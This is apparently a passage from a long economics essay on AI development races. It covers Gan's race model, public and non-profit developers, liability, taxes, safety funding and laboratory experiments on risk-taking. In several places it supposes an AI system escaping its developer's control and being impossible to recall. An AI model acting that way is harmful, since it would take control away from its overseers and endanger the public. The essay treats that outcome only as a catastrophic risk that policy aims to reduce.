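In the last row, one developer almost stops capability research and its rivals cut theirs by less than a third. Most of the fall in the probability of catastrophe comes from the first developer's own cut. Each developer contributes a third of the hazard at the start, so the probability would have fallen to about 61% even if the other two had stayed at 50%. The rivals' cuts lower it by another four points.

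Gan's formula implies that a developer using 35% of its computing for capability research finishes in about 20 months, compared with 18 at full speed. Converting one company would therefore delay the arrival date by about two months, rather than give society years to prepare.

The restrained developer takes 69 months, and its chance of winning the prize falls from a third to about 1%. A company with investors could hardly choose that, but an owner that doesn't need the prize could, which is an argument for public or non-profit ownership. However, Gan assumes that the restrained developer's computing power keeps doubling every six months, and somebody would have to pay for those chips with almost no prospect of getting the money back.

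It also matters which developer slows down. Gan gives all three developers the same capability at the start and adds up their hazards, so it makes no difference which one a government picks. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger depends only on the most advanced firm. A government that bought the second-place firm and slowed it down would not change the current danger, but slowing the leader would reduce it, at least until the other firm caught up. Fudenberg and Koh add that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms took any of society's losses into account, as a public owner presumably would.

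### Why rivals might speed up instead

The rivals in the table all slow down, but this depends on the size of the prize. In Gan's notation, where Π is the prize, B the stake that every developer keeps and p a developer's chance of winning, one more month of head start raises that developer's expected payoff by the fraction

κ × Πp(1 − p)/(B + Πp)

where κ is 0.075, the strength of the link between arriving early and winning.

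When one of three level developers holds back, p rises for the other two, from a third towards a half. This has two effects. The product p(1 − p) gets larger, because an extra month shifts the odds most in an even contest between two, and that encourages the rivals to speed up. But B + Πp gets larger as well. The rivals now expect more if nothing goes wrong, so the same gain is a smaller fraction of what a catastrophe would destroy, and that encourages them to slow down. The second effect wins when the prize is large. For a small act of restraint among N level developers, the condition for rivals to slow down is

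Π/B > N(N − 2)

With three developers, the right-hand side is 3 × 1, or 3. Gan's baseline prize is exactly three times the stake, so rivals don't react to a slight restraint but slow down in response to a large one. For other prizes, the formula gives the following values for a month's head start.

| Size of the prize | All three level (p = 1/3) | One holds back somewhat (p = 0.4) | One almost stops (p close to 1/2) |
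|---|---|---|---|
| Π = 6B | 3.3% | 3.2% | 2.8% |
| Π = 3B (baseline) | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.3% |
| Π = B | 1.3% | 1.3% | 1.3% |

The change from 1.25% to 1.29% and back to 1.25% is too small to show in the bottom row. So if a tax or some other policy shrank the prize until it equalled the stake, everyone would race less, but rivals would give practically no help to a developer that restrained itself. The two policies would therefore do little to reinforce each other.

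The threshold rises quickly with the number of developers, to 8 with four and 15 with five. With only two it is zero, so a rival always slows down. These results apply to small changes among developers that start level. Developers in Gan's model also choose their pace only once, whereas a real company could watch a newly cautious competitor for a year before deciding how to respond.

### Adding a public developer

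In Gan's calculations, adding a developer that races like the others raises the chance of catastrophe. With two developers, each puts 11% of its computing into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe is 53%. With three, the figures are 50% and 75%. With four, each developer puts in the maximum of 95%, they finish in under 15 months, and the chance of catastrophe is 81%. Developers race harder because each newcomer is one more rival to take the prize from, and because each developer bears a smaller share of the hazard it adds.

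These figures assume that the industry's total hazard at a given pace doesn't depend on the number of developers. Gan also models the case where each new developer adds its own full share of hazard. Developers may then race slightly less hard when a fourth joins, but total risk still rises because there are more of them.

On these figures, it is safer for a government to merge companies than to compete with them. Merging three developers into two would reduce the danger more than persuading one of the three to stop (to 53%, compared with 57%), but the gap is too small to mean much because the two calculations make different assumptions about hazard. According to *Should there be just one western AGI project*, a merger would probably reduce racing between western projects, but its effect on the race with China is unclear because the United States might speed up or slow down.

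A careful new public laboratory would have almost no effect on the companies if it were very slow. In Gan's contest, a fourth developer that took 69 months while the others took 18 would have less than a 1% chance of the prize, so the others would have no reason to change their plans. Adding a slow laboratory also removes none of the existing danger, whereas slowing an existing company at least removes that company's contribution.

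A careful public laboratory therefore matters only if it is fast enough to win sometimes. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues conclude that "cautious public entry" can improve welfare "in some environments". Neither their abstract nor the UChicago Harris account specifies which ones, but the earlier example with five firms illustrates how entry could help. If a public project reached AGI first half of the time, with a 5% chance of catastrophe instead of the companies' 20%, the overall chance would fall to 12.5%, provided the companies didn't change their behaviour. If they responded by cutting safety, their chance of causing a catastrophe would have to rise to 35% to cancel the benefit.

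That margin is comfortable but expensive. If the odds of arriving first are proportional to speed, a project that wins half the time has to be as fast as all five companies combined, and it also has to pay for the additional safety work. A government could try to save money by doing less safety work, but its project would then act like a sixth company in the race. On this evidence, a modest public laboratory is the worst candidate for changing the race, though it may be useful in other ways, such as giving universities access to models.

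### If every developer published its findings

In Gan's paper, the race disappears if every developer publishes its capability findings immediately, so that all of them work from the same frontier. Gan calls this open source in its ideal form. The result bears directly on public funding, although it isn't about ownership.

When a developer works harder, it now moves everybody forward equally, so it gains no lead and its chance of winning the prize stays at 1/N. Its extra effort changes both the hazard and the arrival date by 1/N as much as an industry-wide change would. Because the fraction is the same for both, it cancels out when the developer compares them. The developer therefore weighs the whole hazard against the whole gain from arriving earlier, as a common rule would, and average capability research falls to the same 0.06% of computing.

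Public money may not slow the race by itself, even though public funders of science often require the people they pay to publish. Gan lists three ways in which real releases fall short of the ideal.

A developer that publishes its research six months late has a six-month head start. With Gan's numbers, this raises its chance of beating two level rivals from 33% to 44%. Developers also keep some research private, which gives them a reason to hurry with research they don't have to share. The model also leaves out the fact that published findings reach foreign rivals.

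The second of these is the most serious for a public funder. The result holds only if every developer publishes, and a grant condition binds only the recipient. If a public laboratory publishes everything while three companies publish nothing, the companies can use its discoveries while keeping their own private. They would compete as intensely as before, and may all be further along. A publication requirement would need to cover private developers too, which would make it a form of regulation regardless of who funds the research.

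The effect of a public laboratory also depends on what it publishes. Sharing safety findings doesn't remove anyone's lead in capability. It does lower the danger, but in Gan's model developers respond by racing harder. If safety research becomes 25% more productive, the probability of catastrophe at the old pace falls from 75% to 63%. Developers then raise their capability research from 50% to 61%, which brings the probability up to 66% and cancels about a quarter of the benefit. A public laboratory can produce such findings without being ahead of other developers.

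### Does a non-profit still want to win?

The law doesn't require a public or non-profit developer to go slowly, though the models discussed so far assume that it will. In the standard account, *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* (1980) by the Yale legal scholar Henry Hansmann, a non-profit is defined by the bar on distributing its surplus, which doesn't limit how large it can grow.

Hansmann explained the existence of non-profits by "contract failure". Someone who gives money for famine relief abroad can't easily check whether the food arrived, and an owner who could keep the savings would be tempted to send less. A non-profit can't distribute profits to owners, which removes most of that temptation and gives donors a reason to prefer it. AI safety seems to fit this argument well, since a customer can't know how hard a developer looked for dangerous behaviour before releasing a model.

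But this argument is about cheating customers, and it doesn't imply that a non-profit will be less keen to beat its rivals. Researchers compete to publish first even though they don't own the result, and a charity's director may want it to lead its field. A mission can be a stronger motive than either, if the people who hold it believe that the outcome depends on who succeeds first.

The race model by Armstrong and colleagues, described earlier, does not include money. Its teams cut safety because of "enmity", a preference for their own success over a rival's. A non-profit that trusts nobody else with AGI has as much enmity as the model allows. Two profit-seeking companies with the same shareholders might have almost none, because the shareholders get paid whichever company wins.

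*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses the same model to study a pledge by developers to share extreme profits. A pledge that gave more to the firms that lost the race would weaken the motive to cut safety. Barring a single developer from distributing profits does not change what its rivals would receive if they lost, and it changes the developer's own motive only if that motive was money.

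There are still two ways in which non-profit status could slow a developer that badly wants to win. First, a non-profit can't sell shares, and Hansmann himself saw the difficulty of raising capital as a weakness of the form. A developer that can't pay for enough chips is slow whatever its intentions. Second, its charter could commit it to going slowly. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues include commitment devices among the measures that can help, and a charter that the directors can't easily rewrite might persuade rivals that the promise is real. The charter would have to include that promise explicitly, because the bar on distributing profits doesn't limit speed.

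A government developer would most likely pursue national advantage in place of profit. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control over AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion column in The New Indian Express, quotes the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying that "nothing else would matter" if China took the lead. The columnist compares this with a two-player model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, in which a larger advantage for the winner leaves less room for an agreement that both sides would rationally accept. If Bessent means it, the winner's advantage is as large as it can be. In another case in the model, a cautious leader pauses and the side that is behind sprints to overtake it. According to the columnist, the sprint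 stops when the side that is behind comes to fear a catastrophe more, and restricting its supply of chips doesn't have the same effect.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that countries may overestimate what they would gain by winning, and that racing makes their opponents more likely to race. If the officials running a public developer accepted this, they would have much less reason to hurry. If they agreed with Bessent, they might hurry more than a company does, because a company has to consider how much its shareholders would lose in a catastrophe.

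## Models of who pays for safety: customers, courts and public budgets

Slowing down gives a developer, public or private, more time for safety research but not necessarily the money for it. Much of that research also earns its funder nothing. Economists explained why companies neglect such research long before anyone applied the argument to AI.

*The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research* (Richard Nelson, 1959) explains why profit-seeking firms spend less on basic research than would be best for society. A firm funds research only up to the point where its own gain covers the cost. But basic research often proves useful in industries where the firm sells nothing, sometimes decades later, so other firms collect much of the benefit. Nelson expected the shortfall to be smaller at firms with many product lines, because they can use more of what their research discovers.

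Kenneth Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, added that knowledge is hard to sell. A buyer can't judge what information is worth without seeing it, and after seeing it has no need to pay. Patents and secrecy help the seller but limit the use of knowledge that costs almost nothing to share. Research may also fail, and firms can't easily insure against that, because a fully insured researcher would have little reason to try. Arrow concluded that governments, or other bodies not run for profit, would have to pay for some of the research.

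The same reasoning applies to capability research, because rivals copy each other's methods. But a company that builds a stronger model also takes customers from those rivals, an incentive that safety research lacks. In the race models, this incentive makes companies do too much capability research rather than too little.

### Which safety work pays for itself

A bank will pay more for a model that doesn't misquote its interest rates, but it has little reason to pay extra for one that refuses to help a fraudster imitate somebody's voice, because the victims are strangers to the bank. The private incentive to prevent a rare catastrophe is somewhere in between, since the catastrophe would ruin the developer as well as everyone else.

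Safety work and product development overlap. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it a better product and may also make it less dangerous. A government that paid for "safety" in general could easily end up funding product improvements that companies would have made anyway.

If public money is to pay for the safety research that customers and courts don't, somebody has to decide where the researchers should work. *Academic Freedom, Private-Sector Focus, and the Process of Innovation* (Philippe Aghion, Mathias Dewatripont and Jeremy Stein, 2008) starts from the premise that a university lets scientists choose their own problems, while a company tells them what to work on and has to pay them more in return.

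Suppose a scientist costs $100,000 a year at a university and $150,000 at a company. The company can direct the scientist to work on the next step towards a product, which gives a 10% chance of completing it. At the university, the scientist chooses what to work on and works on that step only half the time, so the chance is 5%. The company pays an extra $50,000 for five percentage points, which is worthwhile only if the step is worth more than $1 million. Early steps are usually worth less, because many later steps must also succeed before there is a product to sell. So early research belongs in universities and late research in companies, and an idea that moves to a company too soon may never be finished.

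By this reasoning, universities should look for new ways to understand what happens inside a model, and companies should turn the successful ones into routine checks. This fits AI imperfectly, because a safety method may never lead to a product and so can be worth little to a company even when it is nearly finished. Some early work also needs access to the most capable models, which companies control, and academics who are free to choose their topics may choose something other than safety.

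### What customers will pay for

The argument that markets will fund safety is strongest for everyday mistakes. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that provides a language model and several firms that build products on it, such as competing travel agencies with a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency loses reputation or pays a fine. Safety training makes these accidents rarer, with diminishing returns.

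The provider first decides how much to spend on training that helps all the agencies. Each agency then negotiates a fee with the provider, decides whether to pay for more training on its own data, and competes for customers.

Competition makes the agencies spend more on safety than would be most profitable for the industry as a whole. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can expand by taking sales from the others. A cartel that maximised the combined profit of the agencies and the provider would spend less, because it would ignore sales that merely moved from one agency to another.

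Tsoy's formulas show how much less safety data a cartel would choose. Suppose the agencies offer similar services (0.8 on a scale where 1 means identical) and doubling the safety data halves the cost of accidents. Two competing agencies would each aim for about 1.3 times as much safety data as they would in a cartel, and five would each aim for 1.9 times as much as in a cartel of five. However, each of the five has smaller sales and profits than each of the two, and so less reason to invest. Each therefore aims for about a fifth less safety data than with two agencies, which means that adding competitors makes each chatbot somewhat less safe.

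The provider, which represents a company like OpenAI or Anthropic, may spend too little on safety because its training makes every agency's chatbot safer, but it receives only part of the benefit through fees. If it gets half of the gain from its model and the agencies do some training of their own, it could collect as little as a quarter of the safety data that would maximise the industry's profit. This figure assumes a flat subscription fee and that the provider's data suit the agencies' tasks moderately well. The agencies would be willing to pay for more as a group, but each negotiates separately.

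Governments can correct this in several ways. In the model, a minimum safety standard never reduces total safety investment, though one that is too strict could make agencies give up the chatbot or drive the provider out of the market. Higher fines for accidents also raise investment, but reduce profits. A subsidy most directly addresses the bargaining problem by giving public money for safety to the provider, which would still seek profit. Tsoy suggests that taxes on the companies involved could finance part of the subsidy.

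Tsoy's model covers only ordinary errors and explicitly excludes catastrophic risks. It also has a single AI provider, so it includes no race to build a better system. A travel agency that loses customers over bad advice will demand a more reliable chatbot, but it has no comparable reason to pay for research into whether a much stronger system might escape its developer's control.

### How much a company should owe for harm

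Liability gives a company a reason to care about people who are not its customers. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) ask how much a company should have to pay after a disaster so that it releases its system at the best time for society.

In the simplest version, one company has a system that is either safe or unsafe. A safe system earns the company a profit and gives consumers a surplus, meaning value beyond the price they pay. An unsafe system causes a catastrophe, and the company pays for some or all of the damage. The company can release the system immediately or test it for a period first, but the tests may miss the danger.

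It might seem obvious that the company should pay for all the harm. But it would then bear the whole loss from a bad release while leaving part of the gain from a good one to its customers, so it would be too cautious. The company's timing matches the best timing for society when

(total harm − liability) ÷ liability = consumer surplus ÷ profit

Suppose that a safe system brings a profit of 10 and a consumer surplus of 20, and that an unsafe one does harm of 100. The right-hand side is then 2, so liability has to be about 33, which leaves about 67 of the harm uncompensated. If the only choice were to release now or never, society would gain on average from a release if the chance of an unsafe system was below 23%, and a company with a liability of 33 would have the same cut-off. Full liability would lower the company's cut-off to 9%, and a liability of 10 would raise it to 50%. A liability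 of 33 also leads the company to choose correctly between releasing now and testing first.

This rule leaves victims with two thirds of their losses, which few courts would consider just. A court applying it would also have to estimate the profit and consumer surplus from a system that has probably just failed.

### What a rival does to the calculation

A second company can misalign incentives even if the court sets damages correctly. Using the figures above, suppose that both companies use such similar methods that their systems are either both safe or both unsafe. There is a 25% chance that they are unsafe, and a period of testing would show whether they are.

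Releasing before the tests costs society 2.5 on average compared with waiting. It costs a company 0.83 if it releases alone, or 0.42 if both companies release and split the market, so both should wait. But if the systems prove safe, a company that released first keeps more than half of the market in the next period, which changes the result.

| Share of the market that the first company keeps | Average gain from being first | What the companies do |
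|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.38 | Both wait |
| 60% | 0.75 | Both wait or both release, depending on what each expects of the other |
| 70% | 1.50 | Both release before testing |

In the bottom row, the two companies still divide the market equally, so neither gains anything from taking the risk. The middle row shows what Choi and colleagues call a race driven by the fear of missing out. Both companies would earn more by waiting, but neither wants to be the only one waiting.

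A liability above 42 would make both companies wait even in the bottom row, but the court would also have to know how large the first-mover advantage was. Choi and colleagues would rather reduce the advantage itself, for example through public support for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They also favour public access to computing and data for academic researchers, because a greater variety of methods makes a race less likely in their model. If neither is enough, they see a case for regulating risky releases directly.

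Companies can also release too late. Suppose the chance of an unsafe system is 30%, tests catch only three quarters of unsafe systems, and the first company keeps 55% of the market. If one company releases now, both learn for certain whether their systems are safe, and their combined expected profit is 4.0. If both test and wait, it is 2.6, or 1.3 each. But neither will go first, because the company that did would expect only 0.9 of the 4.0, while its rival would expect 3.2 from watching and following (figures are rounded).

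That example is a poor guide to the worst dangers, because an early release is useful only when the company can withdraw an unsafe system after one period and prevent further damage. If an escaped system could not be recalled, what the company learned from the release would come too late to help. The companies in the model also choose only when to release, not how much to spend on safety. The model therefore shows how liability could delay a release, but not whether the money would go to safety research.

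### Taxes, disagreement and empty pockets

Everyone in these examples agrees about the odds, but in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, João Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles (2026) study regulators and developers who disagree about them. The textbook answer to an externality is a Pigouvian tax, which equals the expected harm. According to Choi and colleagues' summary, this tax doesn't produce the best outcome here because the regulator can't observe what the developer believes about the risk.

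Using the earlier numbers, suppose the regulator thinks there is a 25% chance that a system is unsafe and sets the liability at 33. A developer who puts the chance at 10% expects to earn 9 and pay 3.3, so it releases the system, although the regulator expects a loss. The liability would have to exceed 90 to stop this developer, and 490 to stop one who puts the chance at 2%.

The effect of a tax payable on release depends less on the developer's optimism, and a tax of 10 would stop both developers. However, if the second developer thinks the risk is 2% because it has run excellent tests, the tax would block a product that society should want. Guerreiro and his co-authors propose regulating in two stages, with separate rules for experiments and public release. In a 2023 version of the paper, they found that mandatory testing combined with liability comes close to the best outcome if tests are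 cheap, even when developers can't pay for all the harm they cause.

Steven Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) analyses people and firms whose assets are smaller than the harm they might do. They have too little reason to be careful, because they can't lose more than they own, however bad the accident. If the company in the example owns only 10, it will release the system whenever the chance of disaster is below 50%, whether a court would order it to pay 33 or 100.

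Large AI companies have more to lose, but possibly not enough to cover the harm from a major accident. US government agencies value preventing one death at very roughly $10 million. At that rate, an accident that killed a million people would do $10 trillion of harm, about five times Anthropic's market value after its first day of trading. Much of that market value would disappear in the same accident, and no court would be left to award damages if everyone died.

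Insurance can add to the money available to pay claims. An insurer that can tell careful developers from careless ones can charge the careless ones more, which rewards caution before anything goes wrong. But insurers also have limited capital, and a flaw in one widely used model could produce thousands of claims at once, so they would have to cap payouts. Neither the insurer nor a developer without other assets would have a financial reason to worry about harm above the cap.

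Gabriel Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, suggests awarding punitive damages after smaller accidents that could have become uninsurable disasters. The developer would then have to pay for the risk it took while it still has the money to do so. This is probably the best way to make liability work for extreme risks, but it requires that a smaller accident happen first and that a court can judge how much worse it might have been.

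### How much a society should spend

Public budgets are the remaining source of money for safety when customers won't pay for it and courts can't collect damages. Charles Jones's *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025) uses the value people place on their own survival to estimate how large that budget should be.

If preventing one death is worth $10 million, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person. That is more than a year of US output per head, roughly $86,000. Spread over 20 years, it comes to more than 5% of output a year. Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States in effect gave up about 4% of its output to deal with a mortality risk of around 0.3%.

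The 5% figure assumes that the money removes the entire risk, but nobody knows how much it would remove. Cutting a 1% risk by a tenth, or eliminating a 0.1% risk, would justify spending $10,000 per person, or about 0.6% of output a year over the 20 years. Jones therefore tries a wide range of assumptions about the size of the risk and the effect of spending. Under most of them, it is worth spending at least 1% of output a year, even without counting the lives of future generations.

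For the United States, 1% is around $300 billion a year, far more than anyone now spends on AI safety. The estimate assumes that the value economists infer from small risks, such as from the extra pay for dangerous jobs, also applies to the death of everyone. It also treats society as a single decision-maker, but in practice AI developers can change their own plans in response to government funding.

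### Extra safety research in a race

Gan calculates that response by raising the safety share for all three developers in the race model from its usual 5% and letting them choose their capability research again.

| Safety share for every developer | Capability research chosen in the race | Probability of catastrophe in the race | Probability under a common rule on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75% | 5.8% |
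| 10% | 59% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

If the developers had kept capability research at 50%, Gan's equations imply that a 25% safety share would have cut the probability of catastrophe to about 46%. Their extra speed therefore cancels roughly a quarter of the benefit, much as it did when Gan made safety research more productive, so safety funding can still reduce the risk in a race.

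The response may well be smaller in reality. In the bottom row, developers put 25% of their computing into safety and 75% into capability research, which leaves none for customers. A company with shareholders to satisfy would keep serving customers, so it would have less computing available to speed up capability research.

Even with no speed-up, a fivefold increase in the safety share would achieve much less than a common rule with safety research still at 5%. The gap would be narrower if less of the safety learning in the model came simply from time passing.

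### Whose computing power?

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares two ways to increase the share of computing spent on safety, taking it from serving customers or from capability research. This companion model has one regulated developer and no rivals that respond, but a 12-month limit on delay represents the risk that another developer overtakes it. The developer starts with 50% of its computing in capability research, 5% in safety and 45% in serving customers.

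Shifting computing to safety research slows development if the computing comes from capability research, but not if it comes from customers. Slower development brings more safety knowledge but also longer exposure to danger. On balance, the same amount of safety computing removes 25% more hazard if it comes from capability research than if it comes from customers.

But delay also hurts customers, who wait longer for better AI. The takeoff period ends when AI surpasses human scientists. Capability research then stops, which frees its chips for other work. If those chips can serve customers immediately, customers lose a lot of services with each month of delay. They lose much less if the chips are unsuitable or demand is too low. Gan measures these lost services in index units and calculates how much hazard each source removes per unit lost.

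| Can the freed chips serve customers? | Hazard removed per unit of lost services, taking from customers | Hazard removed per unit, taking from capability research | Cheaper source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, at once | 0.084 | 0.062 | Customers |
| No | 0.084 | 0.111 | Capability research |

If customers' share of computing after the takeoff period is below 63.5%, diverting resources to safety from capability research does less harm than diverting them from customers. Above that share, the reverse is true. But each further cut hurts customers more than the last, so if a government wanted much more safety research, capability research should at some point contribute too, whatever happens to the chips.

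Real companies may already be past that point for a different reason. If capability research starts with more than about 64% of computing, cutting its share by one percentage point causes so little delay that it becomes the better source in either case. Gan calculates from Anthropic's registration statement that at least 73% of its spending on computing in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers. On those figures, the computing should come from capability research. But the 73% includes free users, internal use and some safety work, so capability research's share could be below 64%.

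The result also depends on how quickly extra computing loses value to customers. In the baseline, customers need four times the computing to get twice the value, and the threshold is 63.5%. If they needed 16 times as much, the threshold would be far above 100%, so capability research would always be the cheaper source. If they needed only about two and a half times as much, the threshold would fall to 43%, and customers would be the cheaper source even if they could never use the freed chips. Gan describes this assumption as a choice about how to value services, not an estimate.

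The timing of safety research also matters a good deal. If customers give up 11.5% of the value of their services during the takeoff period, a developer that spreads the extra safety research evenly can raise safety's share of its computing from 5% to 14.8%, which lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 58%. For the same loss of services, a developer that puts more than a third of its computing into safety at the start and returns to 5% by the halfway point in capability lowers the probability to 51%. Knowledge gained early protects against everything that comes later, and early models are less useful to customers anyway.

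That is an argument for paying for safety research before it looks urgent. It assumes that methods developed on weak systems still work on strong ones. The argument would also weaken if safety research became much more productive as models improved, though productivity would have to more than triple over the takeoff period before waiting could be the better choice.

The developer in Gan's models gives up computing power for safety, whereas a government has to raise money for it. Jones ends by asking whether a tax on GPUs, the chips that run most AI systems, should fund safety research. Such a tax would also slow capability research a little. Because returns to research diminish in both of Gan's models, a tax that left developers with 20% fewer chips would slow it by only about 11%. The tax would also take chips from companies' own safety teams, so it would increase safety research overall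 only if the revenue bought more than those teams gave up.

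## Experiments in which people choose between speed and safety

In the race models, developers work out which pace is best for them and keep to it. Experiments can test whether people behave similarly when they compete for real money, although the sums are small and the players don't run AI companies.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, by Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), reports the experiment closest to an AI race. The results did not support their main hypotheses, which they had registered before collecting data. Players were no more likely to choose the safe option when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and a test of their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices.

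### How the race worked

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited people online and matched them in pairs, with each person playing a company in a technology race. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. Choosing Unsafe also earned a player more points in that round. If both players chose Safe, they earned 1 point each, and if both chose Unsafe, they earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player earned 0.6. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

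The player with more steps at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied got 50 each. A winner could then lose everything they had earned in the race to a setback. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, for example, a winner who chose Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything.

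The formulas in the paper give the expected points for players who make the same choice in every round. The last column shows how often real players chose Unsafe from the second round on.

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Safe against Unsafe | Unsafe against Safe | Unsafe choices observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 5 | 109 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 5 | 49 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 5 | 12 | 56% |

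For these fixed strategies, the game is a stag hunt at 60% and 90%, so each player does best by matching the other. Players in the 90% group still chose Unsafe more than half the time, although two who trusted each other could have earned more than eight times as much as two who always chose Unsafe.

Of 471 recruits, 340 finished, and the main regressions use 2,888 decisions by 338 people. The shares of Unsafe choices at 60% and 90% risk differ by less than one percentage point, with a margin of error of about six points (somewhat more if we allow for partners influencing each other). A large effect of the higher risk is therefore unlikely, but a small one is possible.

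The 10% group looks different, but Fernández Domingos and Han added it after seeing the first results. The gap of about eight points is statistically significant in a simple comparison but not in the regressions, which account for the players' backgrounds and the link between partners. The groups also played on different dates, and 69% of the 10% group were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group.

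### What the players seemed to react to

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that players copied their rivals. A player who otherwise had a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe had about a 70% chance after seeing the rival choose it in the previous round. Players who chose Unsafe in the first round were also somewhat more likely to choose it later.

The paper also reports that players who had fallen behind took more risk, the finding that gave it its title, but the evidence for this is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, being one step further ahead lowered the chance of choosing Unsafe from 50% to about 43%, but this estimate is significant in only one of the two full regressions. When players had just chosen Unsafe themselves, those further ahead were more likely to choose it again. Across all situations, players who were ahead chose Unsafe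 slightly more often on average, if anything. That average could hide a real effect of falling behind, because players can get ahead in this race only by choosing Unsafe more often than their rival, so habitual risk-takers end up in front. An older experiment by Nieken and Sliwka avoids this problem by giving one player a head start. It found that players who started behind tended to take higher risks, according to *Gambling in risk-taking contests* (Embrey, Seel and Reiss, 2024).

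These patterns are more interesting than the registered tests but deserve less confidence. Researchers who register a test commit to one comparison before seeing the result, while those who search afterwards can try many. With 20 unrelated comparisons at the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. The copying effect in the main regressions is strong enough to hold up even if many comparisons were tried, but it is weaker in the type of regression that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered, which allows for some pairs being riskier than others throughout. In that regression, a rival's Unsafe choice raises the chance that a player who had just chosen Safe will choose Unsafe next from 50% to 57%, compared with about 65% in the main regressions, and the effect narrowly misses significance.

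It is also unclear whether players really copy their rivals, because the rival's last move was not assigned at random and was partly a reaction to what the player had done earlier. Pairing people with a computer that chose Unsafe at random would settle this.

Fernández Domingos and Han recommend reducing competitive pressure, but their experiment can't show that competition caused the unsafe choices. Every player had a rival and every race had the same £2 prize, so there was no comparison group with less competition or a smaller prize.

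The harm also differed from an AI catastrophe. A setback affected only the winner's earnings, so a player could avoid it by coming second, whereas coming second would not protect anyone from an AI system that had escaped human control. At a maximum risk of 90%, the best reply to a rival who always chooses Unsafe is to play Safe once and then Unsafe, which keeps the player half a step behind. This earns about 17 points on average, compared with 7 for matching the rival from the start.

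### Contests with a smaller first prize

The key variable in Gan's race model is the size of the winner's advantage, and Andersson, Holm and Wengström (2016) varied something very similar in *Grind or Gamble?*. In Copenhagen, 237 people competed in groups of three for 360 Danish crowns (about $61) in total. Players could pay to raise their expected score (called effort) or to widen the range of scores they might get, which made both very good and very bad results more likely. The instructions compared this to firing an old cannon. Moving the cannon forward helps every shot, while a longer barrel makes it less stable, so some shots go further and others fall short.

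Each group played five rounds under each of four ways of dividing the same money, in an order that varied between sessions.

| First, second and third prize (crowns) | Effort predicted | Effort observed | Risk predicted | Risk observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 360, 0, 0 | 30 | 17.5 | 10 | 5.5 |
| 210, 120, 30 | 18 | 17.3 | 0 | 4.8 |
| 180, 180, 0 | 18 | 17.1 | 0 | 3.8 |
| 150, 120, 90 | 6 | 13.8 | 0 | 3.9 |

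Players took the most risk when the winner got all the prize money. Splitting it between first and second place cut risk-taking by 31% and left effort practically unchanged. Effort fell clearly only when the three prizes were close in size, and it fell by 21% rather than the 80% the theory had predicted.

Shrinking the prize made people gamble less, but they worked almost as hard until the prize was nearly flat. If effort stands for the pace of development, a smaller prize may therefore make a race safer without slowing it much. People also responded much less than fully rational players would have, and if AI developers are similar, the large slowdowns in Gan's calculations are overestimates. However, companies with billions at stake may calculate more carefully than students do, and the risk in this contest harmed no outsiders.

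People in such experiments may take some risks for reasons unrelated to winning. Embrey and colleagues showed players a number that started at 15 and was more likely to fall than to rise. Each player decided when to stop, and whoever stopped at the higher number won €1.50. Players let the number run, as the theory of contests predicts, but they did much the same without a rival, when stopping at once was the best choice. They may simply enjoy gambling. That could also explain some of the Unsafe choices in the AI race, since no one in that experiment played alone.

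Lower profits can speed up research. In *The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation*, Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues (2018) ran a laboratory experiment that varied how much firms earned while they were level with their rivals. When level firms earned less, they invested more in research, as models predict for firms that want to escape close competition. Firms that had fallen behind invested less. A policy that cut everyone's profits except the leader's could therefore speed up a close race.

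People can also want to win for status. Embrey and colleagues describe an experiment by Kirchler and others in which financial professionals took more risk when they were ranked against each other, even if the ranking didn't affect their pay. Students did so only when it did. Professionals are probably the better comparison for people who run AI laboratories. If so, a developer whose staff can't profit from winning might still race for status.

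### Pay that tolerates early failure

Safety research that won't earn money soon needs people who can spend time on work that may fail. In *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, Ederer and Manso (2013) tested how pay affects people's willingness to take on such work, using an experiment with 379 people at Harvard Business School's laboratory. Each person ran a computerised lemonade stand for 20 periods, choosing its location, price and recipe. A letter from the previous manager described a recipe that worked well in the business district. The school was the most profitable location, but it needed a very different recipe, so players who searched for that recipe were likely to earn less at first than if they had kept the manager's.

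The main comparison was between three pay schemes.

| Pay | Ended at the best location | Average profit per period |
|---|---|---|
| Half of all profits | 40% | 96 |
| Fixed wage | 60% | 102 |
| Half of the profits from the last ten periods only | 80% | 111 |

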